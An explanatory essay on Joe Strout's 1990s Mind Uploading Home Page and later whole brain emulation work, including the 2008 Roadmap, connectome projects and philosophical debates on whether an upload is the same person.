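# Joe Strout's Mind Uploading Home Page and later thinking on whole brain emulation

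## What the Mind Uploading Home Page was

Mind uploading is the idea of copying a person's mind from the brain into an artificial system, such as a computer, that then runs it. A mind's substrate is the physical material it runs on, which can be natural, like neurons, or artificial, like computer chips. An upload is a mind that has been copied and run in this way, and nobody has made one yet. In 2025, Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* reported that a psychologist at the Georgia Institute of Technology fully expects uploading to happen one day but thinks science is "nowhere close" to it.

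A human brain holds roughly 85 billion neurons, nerve cells that pass signals to one another across junctions called synapses, and a single neuron may connect to as many as 10,000 others. Many neuroscientists believe that memory and personality lie in the patterns of those signals, according to *The Neuroscientist Who Wants To Upload Humanity To A Computer*, Popular Science's 2014 profile of Randal Koene. If they are right, someone who recorded a brain in enough detail could in principle build a software model that behaves as that brain would, usually called a whole brain emulation. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes doing this either by gradually replacing the parts of a brain or by scanning the whole brain and loading the result into a computer.

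From 1994, Joe Strout, then an aspiring neuroscientist, ran a website on mind uploading. His *Mind Uploading Home Page* (Strout, 2006) defined uploading as the still hypothetical process of "copying one's mind" from the brain, its natural substrate, to an artificial one. Copying can leave two minds where a transfer would leave one, and much of the dispute about uploading comes from that difference. On other pages, however, Strout wrote of minds being "transferred".

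### Predecessors, and the word "uploading"

The idea was decades old by then. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the British scientist J. D. Bernal imagined human brains living on in mechanical bodies and linked to one another. Novelists took up the theme after the Second World War. Koene first encountered the idea at thirteen in Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars* (1956), whose citizens spend the time between lives in the memory banks of a central computer. SF Encyclopedia lists later stories, including Frederik Pohl's "The Schematic Man" (1969), about a man who encodes himself as a computer program.

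Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, turned the theme into a proposal in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986). He imagined a patient who stays awake while a robot surgeon works on the exposed brain. The surgeon measures a clump of about 100 neurons, writes a program that models the clump, and wires the program in through tiny relays. The patient can press a button to switch back and forth between the neurons and the program. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the clump and starts on the next, until the computer is doing everything the brain did. Moravec presented this as a real and desirable possibility. His motive was the "annoying certainty" that superintelligent machines will overtake humans in every area, and will shut them out of all the interesting developments unless humans keep up. His book *Mind Children* brought the scene to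 a wider public in 1988. A year later, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle wrote a technical report on how one might analyse the structure of an entire human brain, cell by cell.

Moravec's influence on Strout's site is documented. Strout's reading list, *References* (2002), includes *Mind Children*, and he also cited the book in a 1998 article when he discussed gradual replacement. The list also has two books by the nanotechnology theorist K. Eric Drexler, Robert Ettinger's *The Prospect of Immortality*, which made the case for freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, and a 1994 essay by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?" The motto on Strout's home page, "Robots shall inherit the Earth; and they shall be Us...", sounds like a reply to Minsky's title, but Strout gave no source for it. Neither Bernal's book nor Merkle's report is among the books and articles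 on the list, so they may resemble the site without having influenced it.

Strout did not coin "uploading" either. Moravec's 1986 essay used "transmigration" and "mind transfer", and as late as November 1993, in *Souls in Silicon*, Pohl and Moravec had a doctor offer a dying patient a "mind transplant". By then, contributors to *Extropy*, a magazine for people who hoped to surpass human limits through technology, were already writing about uploads. The bibliography in Filiss's *Uploading* lists three *Extropy* titles containing the word, by David Justin Ross (1992), Merkle (1993) and Robin Hanson (1994), later an economist. In 1998 Strout wrote only that the process had various names, of which "mind uploading" was the most widespread. Outside these circles, "uploading" meant, and still means, sending a file to another computer. Goertzel (2002) began *Liberating Minds from Brains* by distinguishing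 the futurists' sense from this everyday one.

### Strout and his site

Popular Science called Strout an Ohio-born computer buff and a self-described immortalist. According to the author's note to his 1998 article in the magazine Cryonics, "An Alternative Path to Immortality", he had a bachelor's degree in psychology from Miami University in Ohio and a master's in neuroscience from the University of California, San Diego, and was working on a doctorate in neuroscience. Programming was his main hobby and occasionally his job. He later joined the laboratory of a computational neurobiologist at the Salk Institute. He was still entering the field when he created the site, and having no standing there to lose may have helped. Strout told Popular Science that older neuroscientists would discuss uploading over a beer but could not do so in public, because the topic was too fringe for anyone who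 needed grants.

The site is on the servers of ibiblio, a free digital archive at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. The archive's catalogue entry, *Mind Uploading Home Page*, lists the site under the tags "Philosophy and Psychology" and "Paranormal Phenomena".

The dates in the page footers run from October 8, 1994, to August 10, 2006, the date on the home page. They record when Strout last revised each page, so they don't show when the site opened. Koene recalls finding it in 1994, when he was a master's student in Delft exploring the new medium of the Internet. He joined a discussion group that Strout ran, whose members argued over whether anyone could extract the information in a brain and what to call the process. The footers also give some idea of where Strout's interest went, since he revised the pages on materialism, research, brain slicing and personal identity in 1997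 but left those on population, brain enhancement and duplicate people unchanged after October 1994.

Strout arranged the material in four parts, with the reading list and a glossary at the end, and invited visitors to "explore the science behind the science fiction". The first and longest part, on technology, covers the assumption of materialism, basic neuroscience, uploading procedures, timelines, research and hardware. In *Uploading by the Microtome Procedure*, Strout (1997) thought the procedure nearest to existing technology was to solidify a brain, cut it into very thin slices and scan each slice. The part on philosophy covers what life is, what a person is, and whether an upload would be the same person as the patient. Strout labelled this last question "the Central Issue" in the contents, and answered in *The Issue of Personal Identity* (1997) that sameness comes in degrees.

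Two pages dealt with policy. Strout's *Should Duplication Be Permitted?* (1994) raised the possibility of a law against running several copies of a person at once. *Artificial Reality* (Strout, 1997) described the simulated worlds in which uploads might live. To make such a world seem familiar, a computer would have to calculate air currents, reflections, gravity and friction, and the effect of each on the senses. It would also have to read the simulated motor neurons to move the simulated body. Strout expected shortcuts to make the result good enough. He also worried that people might become addicted to direct brain stimulation or lose touch with reality inside a game.

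The last part, on effects, is the most speculative. Strout (1994), in *Population & Demographics*, expected uploading to worsen crowding if people first lived and had children in biological form and uploaded only as the body failed, since births would continue and fewer people would leave the population. Relief would have to come from artificial bodies that could live on the surface of the moon, or from an orbiting computer, a cubic kilometre of circuitry, with billions of people inside. Strout (1994), in *Brain Enhancements*, described changes that an artificial brain would make easier, such as new senses, a larger working memory, the removal of fear or hunger, and memories swapped between people. He noticed that some of these would undercut others. For example, searching a suspect's memories might settle a criminal case, but not if people could also edit their memories. He wanted, at minimum,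 a ban on altering anyone's brain without that person's fully informed consent, and he thought some alterations might deserve restriction even with consent.

No heading in the contents list concerns dangers from AI. The pages about enhancement, duplication and artificial reality describe hazards from what uploaded people might do to themselves and to one another, and *Brain Enhancements* presents computers as something a person might choose to merge with. The lack of a heading is weak evidence about the whole site, but the contrast with Moravec is marked, since he had presented uploading from the first paragraph as an answer to superintelligent machines.

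### The assumption of materialism

Everything on the site rests on materialism, the premise Strout put at the start of the technology part. Strout (1997), in *Materialism*, defined it as the view that the mind arises from activity in the brain. He contrasted it with dualism, which holds that the mind or soul exists separately from the brain but is connected to it in some way; Descartes, for example, placed the connection in the pineal gland. Strout called the evidence for materialism "overwhelming" and gave two kinds. Damage to specific areas of the brain can disrupt almost any aspect of the mind, including temperament, memory and appetite, and brain imaging can detect activity that accompanies thought.

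Both findings show that the mind depends on the brain, but Strout concluded slightly more than that from them. A dualist who believes that the soul works through the brain would also expect an injured brain to hamper it, much as a damaged radio garbles a broadcast from elsewhere. The specificity of the losses counts against this reply, because if a lesion can change someone's temperament, it is hard to say what the soul was contributing.

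Uploading also requires that a mind can exist without living tissue. A materialist can deny this and hold that a perfect copy of a brain on chips would produce no mind. Strout addressed this elsewhere, in *Directions for the Future* (1997), where he pointed out that networks of very simple artificial units had managed tasks that were notoriously difficult for ordinary computers, such as vision and learning from examples. To him this supported the idea that nothing about the individual neuron need be "magical" and that complex processes like the mind come from the interaction of many. This is reasonable evidence that artificial networks can reproduce the brain's abilities, but not that they would have experiences. Some neuroscientists doubt that even the abilities could be reproduced. Rafael Yuste of Columbia University told Popular Science that the brain's own hardware could prove critical,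 or that random events inside the brain might make it impossible to replicate.

Strout was more careful about conscious experience. He called explaining how consciousness arises from unconscious matter a "nontrivial problem", and he reported two positions without choosing between them. Some scientists suspected that consciousness is a fundamental aspect of the universe, directly related to information processing. Others thought that it requires a very particular arrangement of neural circuits and came about as a by-product of evolution. If the first position is right, an upload that processed the same information as the original brain would presumably be conscious, whereas under the second its consciousness would depend on whether it had kept the right arrangement.

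Moravec began from the premise that mind is entirely the consequence of interacting matter. But if someone can copy a mind from one machine to another, then the mind has an identity apart from any particular machine. Moravec accepted that this has "clear dualistic implications", and he had already put this oddity into the title of his essay.

### A method from nanotechnology

No one in the 1990s could test an uploading procedure, so Strout needed another way to tell serious proposals from fantasies. He borrowed one from Drexler, who had described a discipline called theoretical applied science in an appendix to *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book on molecular machines. Its aim is to establish what might be possible. The theorist often designs a simple device, because the design only has to prove that such a device can exist, regardless of its efficiency or market price. Sometimes the theorist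 can skip the design and just show that some range of devices must include one that would do the job.

Strout described theoretical work on uploading as having three steps. The theorist first argues that some process could achieve uploading, then checks the proposal against existing knowledge in physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience. Finally, the theorist openly states any assumptions needed where that knowledge runs out, so that others can see where the theory is weak.

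One gap in knowledge that Strout discussed was the molecular biology of learning, which researchers in 1997 understood poorly. Without an accurate model of how neural connections change over the long term, he wrote, an upload would have anterograde amnesia, keeping its old memories but unable to form new ones. To narrow such gaps, he proposed simulating very small nervous systems in full, starting with the roundworm *C. elegans*, to find out which physical characteristics affect how they function. He wrote that the worm had "on the order of 100" neurons; the actual count is 302.

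The method suits uploading less well than it suits nanotechnology. Scientists understand the physics and chemistry of a molecular gear well, so a calculation on paper can largely show that it would turn. An emulated brain has to reproduce the features of neurons that matter, and nobody had a complete list of them. Strout saw this difficulty and wrote that forced assumptions were "especially likely" in neuroscience. Nobody can use this kind of argument to predict when the device will be built or what it will cost.

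Strout adopted Drexler's method but not his machines. In 1998, most readers of Cryonics assumed that molecular robots would one day repair frozen patients cell by cell. Strout told them that this might prove insurmountably hard, and that uploading could use micron-scale machinery developed by improving existing techniques.

The glossary shows the same preference for established science. Strout (1994), in *Glossary*, promised the terms readers would meet in "any serious discussion of mind uploading" and then defined eleven. Ten come from textbook neuroscience, such as axon, dendrite, synapse and myelin, and the eleventh is electron microscopy. The glossary leaves out "upload", "substrate" and "emulation". Strout's figure of about a trillion neurons in the human brain is now outdated, and is roughly twelve times the number in Popular Science's profile of Koene.

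## How to read and rebuild a brain: from Strout's procedures to the 2008 Roadmap

### Four ways to copy a brain

Strout's microtome procedure is named after the instrument that cuts tissue thinly enough for a microscope. Technicians harden the brain by filling it with something like paraffin or freezing it to the temperature of liquid nitrogen. They then slice it and scan the slices with an electron microscope, and a computer works out the brain's circuitry from the images. The circuitry then goes into an artificial substrate, which Strout thought would probably be hardware built for simulating brains. When someone starts the simulation, the patient wakes up in "a shiny new body".

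Anatomists had been reconstructing tissue from series of slices for years, but only in tiny pieces, and the work was slow and involved a lot of manual labour. Strout expected automation to remove this obstacle eventually. He also thought the shapes and connections of neurons might not be enough, because a neuron's behaviour also depends on the ratios of chemicals in its synapses and on the distribution of ion channels, the pores in its membrane that let charged atoms through. He thought stains would probably make all of this visible during the scan, though he did not name any that would.

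The site also covered Moravec's robot surgeon, which replaces a conscious patient's brain with a simulation piece by piece. *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* (Strout, 1994) describes the surgeon's manipulator as branching repeatedly into billions of nanometre-scale fingers, which peel back cells, close off blood vessels and sense the electrical and chemical activity of the exposed neurons. Strout called it a neat idea whose complications "boggle the mind", and did not discuss it further.

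He had a more definite objection to replacement by tiny machines. Billions of microscopic devices would enter the brain and settle in or near its neurons, one to each. Each device would monitor its neuron's inputs and outputs until it could predict every response, then kill the neuron and take its place. Strout (1995), in *Uploading by the Nanoreplacement Procedure*, pointed out that a neuron may have inputs many millimetres away and outputs up to a metre away. A device smaller than a cell could not reach them unless it grew to the size and shape of the neuron. A device that had recorded only its neuron's present responses would also lack information about how the neuron changes with experience, a problem Strout did not raise.

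All these procedures destroy the brain. Strout (2002), in *Nondestructive Uploading Procedures*, saw two drawbacks: the patient gets only one chance, and cannot make a backup copy while still in biological form. Scanning a living, active brain would avoid both. Most of the nondestructive techniques on his page came from an article by Yvan Bozzonetti on a cryonics mailing list, and some of the refutations came from Robert Reid at the University of Toronto. Keith Lynch had proposed another technique, correlation mapping, on the same list. Tiny machines would record neurons' activity, and a computer would infer from the correlations which neurons connect to which. The inference could be wrong, because two neurons can fire together when a third drives them both.

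Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) could scan living brains harmlessly, but in an intact human head it resolved detail only down to about a millimetre. Finer detail requires a magnetic field that changes more steeply from place to place. In *Directions for the Future*, Strout wrote that a steep enough gradient across the width of a head appeared impossible.

### Sandberg and Bostrom's Roadmap

In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, held a two-day workshop on what it would take to emulate a human brain. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the institute then used the participants' suggestions to expand an earlier white paper into *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), known by its subtitle as the Roadmap. They adopted a rule, which they credited to the writer Nick Szabo, that anyone proposing an untested technology should list its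 untested assumptions and design experiments to reduce the uncertainty. Strout had taken a similar rule from Drexler.

They began by separating emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes. In a footnote they put this formally. Suppose a brain has a state x that changes under inputs I by a rule f, and produces outputs O by a rule g:

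x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X and rules F and G. It simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as the brain's rule f, once each state of the model has been matched to exactly one state of the brain. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025) uses the same distinction to classify language models as simulations, because they imitate what people write without copying how brains produce it.

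Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial difference between the model and the original grows until they behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then do something the original might have done, though not necessarily what it actually did.

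The 2008 Roadmap lists three capabilities that emulation requires. The first is scanning, which includes preserving the brain and cutting it up. The second is interpretation. Software must align the images, trace each cell, find the synapses, identify the cell types and estimate quantities such as the strength of each synapse. At the time, people did most of the tracing by hand, at one to two hours per cubic micrometre. At that rate, one person would need more than 100,000 years of continuous work to trace a cubic millimetre. The third is simulation of the model, along with enough of a body and a world to keep it functioning. The Roadmap predicts that the body and world will need only a small fraction of the computing power.

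None of this requires anyone to understand how the brain produces intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesized that a complete record of the brain's parts, plus the local rules by which those parts affect one another, would be enough. They conceded that in practice researchers need some understanding to know which data matter and whether the model is working.

They also set out levels of success:

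- Level 1 is a list of the brain's parts at some scale, with their properties and interactions, and a complete three-dimensional scan.
- Level 2 combines these into a database of one brain.
- Level 3 is a running model that shows basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep.
- Level 4 adds the species' full range of behaviour and its capacity to learn.
- Level 5 reproduces one particular brain, with most of its memories and skills. Someone who knew the animal should be able to recognise it.

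The Roadmap largely sets aside a sixth level, which covers social roles, consciousness and personal identity. Only a model at level 5 or above would be an upload in Strout's sense, since the lower levels do not copy a particular person.

### How much detail is enough

A separate scale describes how finely a model represents the brain, and is adapted from one that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at the workshop. The table gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain running in real time.

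| Level of detail | What the model represents | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Modules that process information | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2 | Brain regions and their connections | 0.00003 | no estimate |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Individual neurons firing, with changeable synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
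| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites | 1 million | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene expression | 10 million | 10²⁶ |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 100 million | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | Also where the complexes are in the cell | 1 billion | 10³⁰ |
| 10 | Single molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | no estimate | no estimate |

A model can stop above the bottom row only if the brain has scale separation, meaning that details below some size can be summarised without changing what the brain does. A physicist can predict how the light in a laser grows and decays without following each atom, but a model of a turbulent fluid has to calculate the small swirls along with the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if brains were like turbulent fluids in this respect.

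The Roadmap cites a finding that stimulating a single neuron can alter an animal's decision about what it senses. This shows that individual neurons can matter, but it doesn't count against scale separation, because a model at level 4 already includes every neuron. It remains an open question whether the chemistry inside the neuron can be summarised. The Roadmap proposes to test this by modelling small pieces of brain at several levels of detail and checking where the results begin to differ.

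In the meantime they took an informal poll at the workshop, and the consensus was that emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first. This is weak evidence, since the Roadmap thanks only thirteen participants and nobody had an emulation to check the guesses against. The difference between levels 5 and 6 is important because Sandberg and Bostrom thought that microscopes already had the resolution needed down to level 5, and that the remaining work was to scale up. Beyond level 5, sharper images would help little, because researchers would also have to map proteins and other molecules.

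The forecasts vary by decades depending on the level of emulation. The Roadmap estimated that a million-dollar machine might have enough processing power for level 4 as early as 2019 and for level 6 as early as 2044, if prices followed the trend for supercomputers. On the slower trend for ordinary computers, the dates were 2042 and 2087. The upper-end storage and processing figures that Schons gives for a typical digital neuron in 2025 imply about 8,600 terabytes and nearly 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain, which almost exactly matches the Roadmap's requirements for level 4.

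### Strout and the Roadmap compared

Strout wanted a resolution of 1 to 10 nanometres. The workshop settled on 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across and tracing them requires a considerably finer image. Each of the Roadmap's voxels (three-dimensional pixels) has a volume of 1,250 cubic nanometres, close to the 1,000 of a 10-nanometre cube at the coarse end of Strout's range. A scan at the fine end, 1 nanometre, would produce 1,250 times as many voxels as the Roadmap's.

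A 1.4-litre brain, for example, would contain about 1.1 × 10²¹ voxels of 1,250 cubic nanometres each. At one byte per voxel, the images would take up roughly a zettabyte, or a billion terabytes. Schons puts all the digital storage in the world in 2025 at tens to hundreds of zettabytes. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped to avoid storing the raw images by processing each batch of slices as it arrived and keeping only the traced cells. They calculated that a thousand microscopes with a thousand beams each could do the imaging in under four years if only a tenth of the brain needed the highest resolution.

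They differed over how to handle the slices. In *Directions for the Future*, Strout wanted thick ones, to keep cutting and handling to a minimum, and he hoped that MRI could image slices a millimetre thick at 10 nanometres. The steep magnetic gradients that are impossible across a head are much easier to produce over short distances, and researchers were already reaching 0.05 millimetres in live rats. Sandberg and Bostrom identified a different limit. Water molecules drift during the scan, which they said makes detail finer than about 7.7 micrometres impossible to capture. That is 770 times coarser than Strout's target. (They also mentioned a 30-hour scan that had reached 3.3 micrometres with special equipment, so the figure is not a firm floor.)

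The drift stops in frozen tissue, and Strout's slices might well have been frozen, so this limit does not rule out his idea. But freezing weakens the MRI signal, and nobody had shown MRI resolution near 10 nanometres in a useful volume. The Roadmap relied instead on electron microscopes and very thin slices. Strout had wanted thick slices because thin ones were hard to handle, but a prototype at Harvard dealt with that problem. It could already cut slices under 40 nanometres thick and collect them automatically on a tape.

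Strout, Sandberg and Bostrom all expected destructive scanning, which records a brain's structure by a method that destroys it, to come first. They doubted gradual replacement, the piece-by-piece exchange of living cells for artificial ones. Sandberg and Bostrom gave an argument that Strout's page on the robot surgeon lacks. Gradual replacement would need equipment that could scan a living, changing brain and connect to it seamlessly at a scale below a micrometre while the brain kept working. Anyone able to build such equipment could also use it for the easier task of taking a brain apart and scanning it.

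They also shared Strout's worry that wiring alone might not be enough, and gave a concrete example. Some synapses are "silent" because they lack a receptor they need to respond, but they look the same as active ones under an electron microscope. Sandberg and Bostrom thought researchers might be able to tell the two apart with a newer technique, staining the same slices repeatedly for different molecules before the final electron scan. They listed inferring a synapse's strength and chemistry from images among the main unresolved problems.

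Like Strout, the 2008 Roadmap warned that a model whose synapses could not change would have anterograde amnesia. Slicing might also erase some existing memories, since anything held only in ongoing activity would be lost, probably including the moments just before the scan. The Roadmap argued that this probably would not destroy the person, because people have recovered after near-drowning in cold water temporarily stopped their brain activity.

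### One citation, for someone else's idea

These similarities do not show that Strout influenced the Roadmap. Sandberg and Bostrom do not mention him in their appendix on the history of the idea. They do discuss Merkle's report on analysing a brain's structure, which predates Strout's site, along with Bernal, Clarke, Moravec, Hanson and a 1995 sketch by Eugene Leitl that starts from a frozen brain.

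The Roadmap cites Strout only once, in the next appendix, on nondestructive scanning and gradual replacement, as the source for correlation mapping. The citation is to his home page as a whole, and a reader would naturally take the idea to be his, although Strout had credited it to Lynch. Sandberg and Bostrom described about a trillion nanomachines that would sit in or on neurons and record their activity, but thought it unclear whether activity alone would reveal the connections and memories. Getting the data out would also be difficult. One design for a network of fibres to carry it would take up 30 cubic centimetres, equal to about 41 percent of the brain's blood volume, and might obstruct blood flow.

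The Roadmap's documented use of Strout's site is limited to one proposal. Strout also comes up in the mailing lists where people discussed uploading. In *UPLOAD: advocatus diaboli* (1997), a thread about how much computing an upload would need, one participant recommended asking Strout, who "burns any number of MFlops for hours" on simulations. That shows he had a reputation for practical experience, but it does not connect him to the Roadmap.

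### Worms, flies and mice

Strout thought it "extremely likely" that the first creature uploaded would be an invertebrate, and his candidates were the roundworm *C. elegans* and the medicinal leech. By late 2025 nobody had uploaded any animal, in the sense of reproducing a particular individual. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

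The worm should have been easy to emulate, because it has only 302 neurons and biologists published its connectome, the complete map of connections between them, in 1986. In the 2010s a project called OpenWorm combined this map with models of ion channels and the worm's body. A later Chinese model, BAAIWorm, linked the simulated nervous system to a body that moves towards chemicals and sends sensory signals back. According to Schons, the behaviour of these models remains limited and often inaccurate.

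The worm's history supports the warning about wiring. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom noted that researchers still lacked detailed measurements of its neurons' electrical behaviour, probably because the cells are so small. Even in 2025, the best recordings captured only about 150 of the neurons at once. Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested snails and fruit flies as alternatives, and research on the fly has since moved ahead of research on the worm.

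In October 2024 researchers published the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain, mapping about 140,000 neurons from one female. A male's connectome followed in late 2025 and included the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Researchers made these maps much as Strout had imagined, by slicing, electron microscopy and automated tracing, though people still spend 20 to 30 minutes per neuron correcting the computer's errors. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 of the fly's neurons, and it reproduced known circuits for feeding and grooming. The model had no body, but a separate project, NeuroMechFly, has built a detailed virtual fly body that its developers plan to connect to a nervous system.

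The fly model is the nearest thing yet to what Strout predicted, because its wiring comes from real scanned tissue. But Shiu's team tested it against circuits known from flies in general, so the results don't show whether it kept anything the scanned fly had learned. Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed a suitable test, which is to train an animal, scan it, and see whether the emulation still responds as trained. The chemistry is also missing. Schons reports that no connectome yet labels the molecules at its synapses, which Strout had hoped stains would identify.

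Vertebrates are further behind. A model of the larval zebrafish, simZFish, reproduces how the fish moves in response to what it sees, and its makers have run it in a swimming robot, but the map of the fish's wiring is unfinished. For the mouse, Billeh and colleagues modelled about 52,000 neurons of the visual cortex in 2020, less than a tenth of a percent of the animal's 70 million. They inferred the connections from several datasets and adjusted them until the firing matched recordings from live mice. The model leaves out the rest of the brain and the body. The largest piece of rodent brain imaged in enough detail to trace its wiring was about a cubic millimetre. At more than $1,000 per neuron, a complete mouse connectome would cost over $70 billion.

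For the human brain, Strout's overcount of neurons matters less than it seems, because most of the computation in a detailed model simulates synapses. The site's *A Brief Sketch of the Brain* put the number of synapses at about 10¹⁵, the same figure Sandberg and Bostrom used.

Jianfeng Feng, a mathematician at Fudan University in Shanghai, and his colleagues have simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, using an MRI scan of Feng's brain to set the neurons' density and connections. The model ran on 14,012 graphics processors and took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity, mainly because of delays in moving data between the processors. Its predicted brain scans correlated moderately with Feng's real ones. MRI cannot show individual synapses, so the model does not reproduce the wiring between individual neurons in Feng's brain.

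## Whether the copy is the same person, and Koene's substrate-independent minds

An emulation could have all of a patient's memories and skills and still not be the patient. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 Roadmap lists "personal identity emulation" as success criterion 6c, which an emulation meets if it continues the original mind, either as the same person or as that person's survivor. The Roadmap largely sets the matter aside, but Strout could not, because he was recommending uploading to people who wanted to go on living. In *The Issue of Personal Identity* he wrote that whether the upload is the same person was probably the most common question about uploading.

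### Sameness by degrees

Strout began with the philosopher John Locke, who held that if you remember thinking something, you are the same person as whoever thought it. Modern writers add that real experiences must have caused the memory, so a hypnotist cannot turn you into Napoleon by planting Napoleon's memories.

Copying makes trouble for Locke's test, since both copies remember the same past. Strout listed four possible answers:

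- Both copies are the real person, and both are the same as the original.
- Neither copy is the same as the original, and both are completely new people.
- Both start out the same as the original but become less so as time goes on.
- Both are the same as the original, which would make two people one. That is absurd, so duplication must be impossible, and uploading with it.

Strout defended the third answer. He borrowed from fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, and proposed that one person is the same as another "to the extent that they share a common history". If someone duplicates Bob into Bob-A and Bob-B, all three are the same person at that instant. As Bob-A and Bob-B have separate experiences, they become less the same person as each other and as Bob before the duplication. They will always be somewhat the same person, because nothing can remove the history they share.

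Strout gave no numbers. A simple measure, which is not his, shows how the idea works: divide the years two people share by the total number of distinct years they have lived. Say the duplication happens when Bob is 40. Ten years later Bob-A has lived 50 years, 40 of them as Bob, so he scores 40/50, or 0.8, with the original Bob. Bob-A and Bob-B share 40 years and have lived ten more each, so they score 40/60, or about 0.67, with each other. For a person copied at age a, the scores after t years are:

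copy and original: a / (a + t); copy and other copy: a / (a + 2t)

Neither score ever reaches zero. An ordinary man of 50 also scores 0.8 with himself at 40, which agrees with Strout's claim that copies drift from the original exactly as fast as everyone drifts from their younger self. Strout applied the same rate to the drift between the copies, but on this measure they drift apart faster, because each adds years that the other lacks.

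Treating sameness as a matter of degree also removes the contradiction in the fourth answer. If sameness is all or nothing, and Bob-A and Bob-B are both the same as Bob, then they must be the same as each other. But if each scores 0.8 against Bob, they need not score 1 against each other. At the instant of copying, however, every score is 1 and there are still two people in the room. Strout's account measures how much two people have in common, which does not determine how many people there are.

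A year later, in his article for Cryonics, Strout measured sameness by shared mental traits, such as memories, skills and personality. He did not explain the change. The 1998 account, unlike the earlier one, implies that a stranger who happened to have exactly Bob's traits would be Bob. It also implies that severe amnesia would make Bob much less himself, even though his history would be the same. This account suited Strout's purpose, since an upload that works as the patient's brain did has the patient's traits. He concluded that the patient survives as surely as someone who goes to sleep and wakes up the next morning, and need not mourn her old brain.

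Others had similar ideas before him. Marvin Minsky, in the section *Individual Identities* of *The Society of Mind*, imagined replacing a borrowed boat board by board, and then a brain cell by cell, and wrote that "same" is always a matter of degree. Strout's two discussions of identity do not cite Minsky, who may not have influenced him. Strout did link to *Albert-Jan Brouwer on Personal Identity* (1995), an essay that Brouwer, of Leiden University, had posted to the newsgroup sci.cryonics. Brouwer described a space in which each point is a possible state of mind, with more different states further apart. In this picture, a life is a path through the space, and a new copy starts at the same point as the original.

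Brouwer drew a harsher conclusion than Strout. He thought that if the original dies at the moment of copying, the path continues in the copy and the person lives on. If the original lives a while longer, whatever happens in that time is lost when the original dies, which Brouwer called "degrees of death". He thought a couple of seconds of consciousness would make a copy outdated. If Bob-A died ten years after the duplication, Bob-B would still be two-thirds the same person by the measure above, but Brouwer would see little comfort in that for Bob-A. He was therefore glad that the first methods would probably destroy the brain.

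### One person or two exactly alike

Strout invited Bruce Zimov to take part in the *Forum on Personal Identity* on his site because of Zimov's thoughtful posts to sci.cryonics. Strout argued for a modern version of the memory view, and Zimov argued against him for numerical identity. Things are numerically identical if they are one and the same thing, however much that thing changes. Two new coins from one mint are not numerically identical, even if they are exactly alike.

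Chalmers later gave a clear argument of this kind. He imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. If someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers still dies, so having the same organisation is not enough to make someone the same person. Strout cannot answer this well with his 1998 account, because the twin has all the same traits. He can answer it better with his earlier account, because a twin who merely turned out alike shares no history with Chalmers. But that answer does not work for a copy made from a scan, which does inherit the original's history.

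Chalmers uses that case in his argument from nondestructive uploading. Someone scans Dave without harming him and starts an upload, so BioDave and DigiDave now both exist. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and keeps Dave's possessions and friends. If DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave.

One reply is that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. DigiDave would then be Dave only if BioDave were gone, so Dave's survival would depend on what had happened to somebody else. Chalmers thinks the best reply comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who discussed a person whose brain hemispheres go into two bodies. Neither of the resulting people is numerically identical to the original, but Parfit held that the original has another relation to both, which one might call survival,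 and that this relation is what matters. Dave could likewise survive as both BioDave and DigiDave.

Parfit's reply is also the best one open to Strout. He can concede the point about numerical identity to his opponents and deny that anyone needs such identity. This leaves a practical problem, since both survivors may claim Dave's house.

Philosophers disagree about whether the copy is the same person. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey that asked 931 of them about a machine that destroys a person and builds a duplicate elsewhere from new matter. Thirty-eight percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 percent towards the view that the person dies. Among those who held a psychological view of identity, as Strout did, 67 percent favoured survival and 22 percent death.

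### Whether speed matters

An upload without experiences would arguably be nobody, so Chalmers first asks whether an upload could be conscious. He imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did. The person still behaves normally and says nothing has changed. If consciousness disappeared along the way, it would either vanish when a single neuron was replaced or fade while the person insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that the person would stay conscious. The argument works only if chips can match neurons perfectly, which Yuste and others doubt, and if nobody could be so badly mistaken about their own experience.

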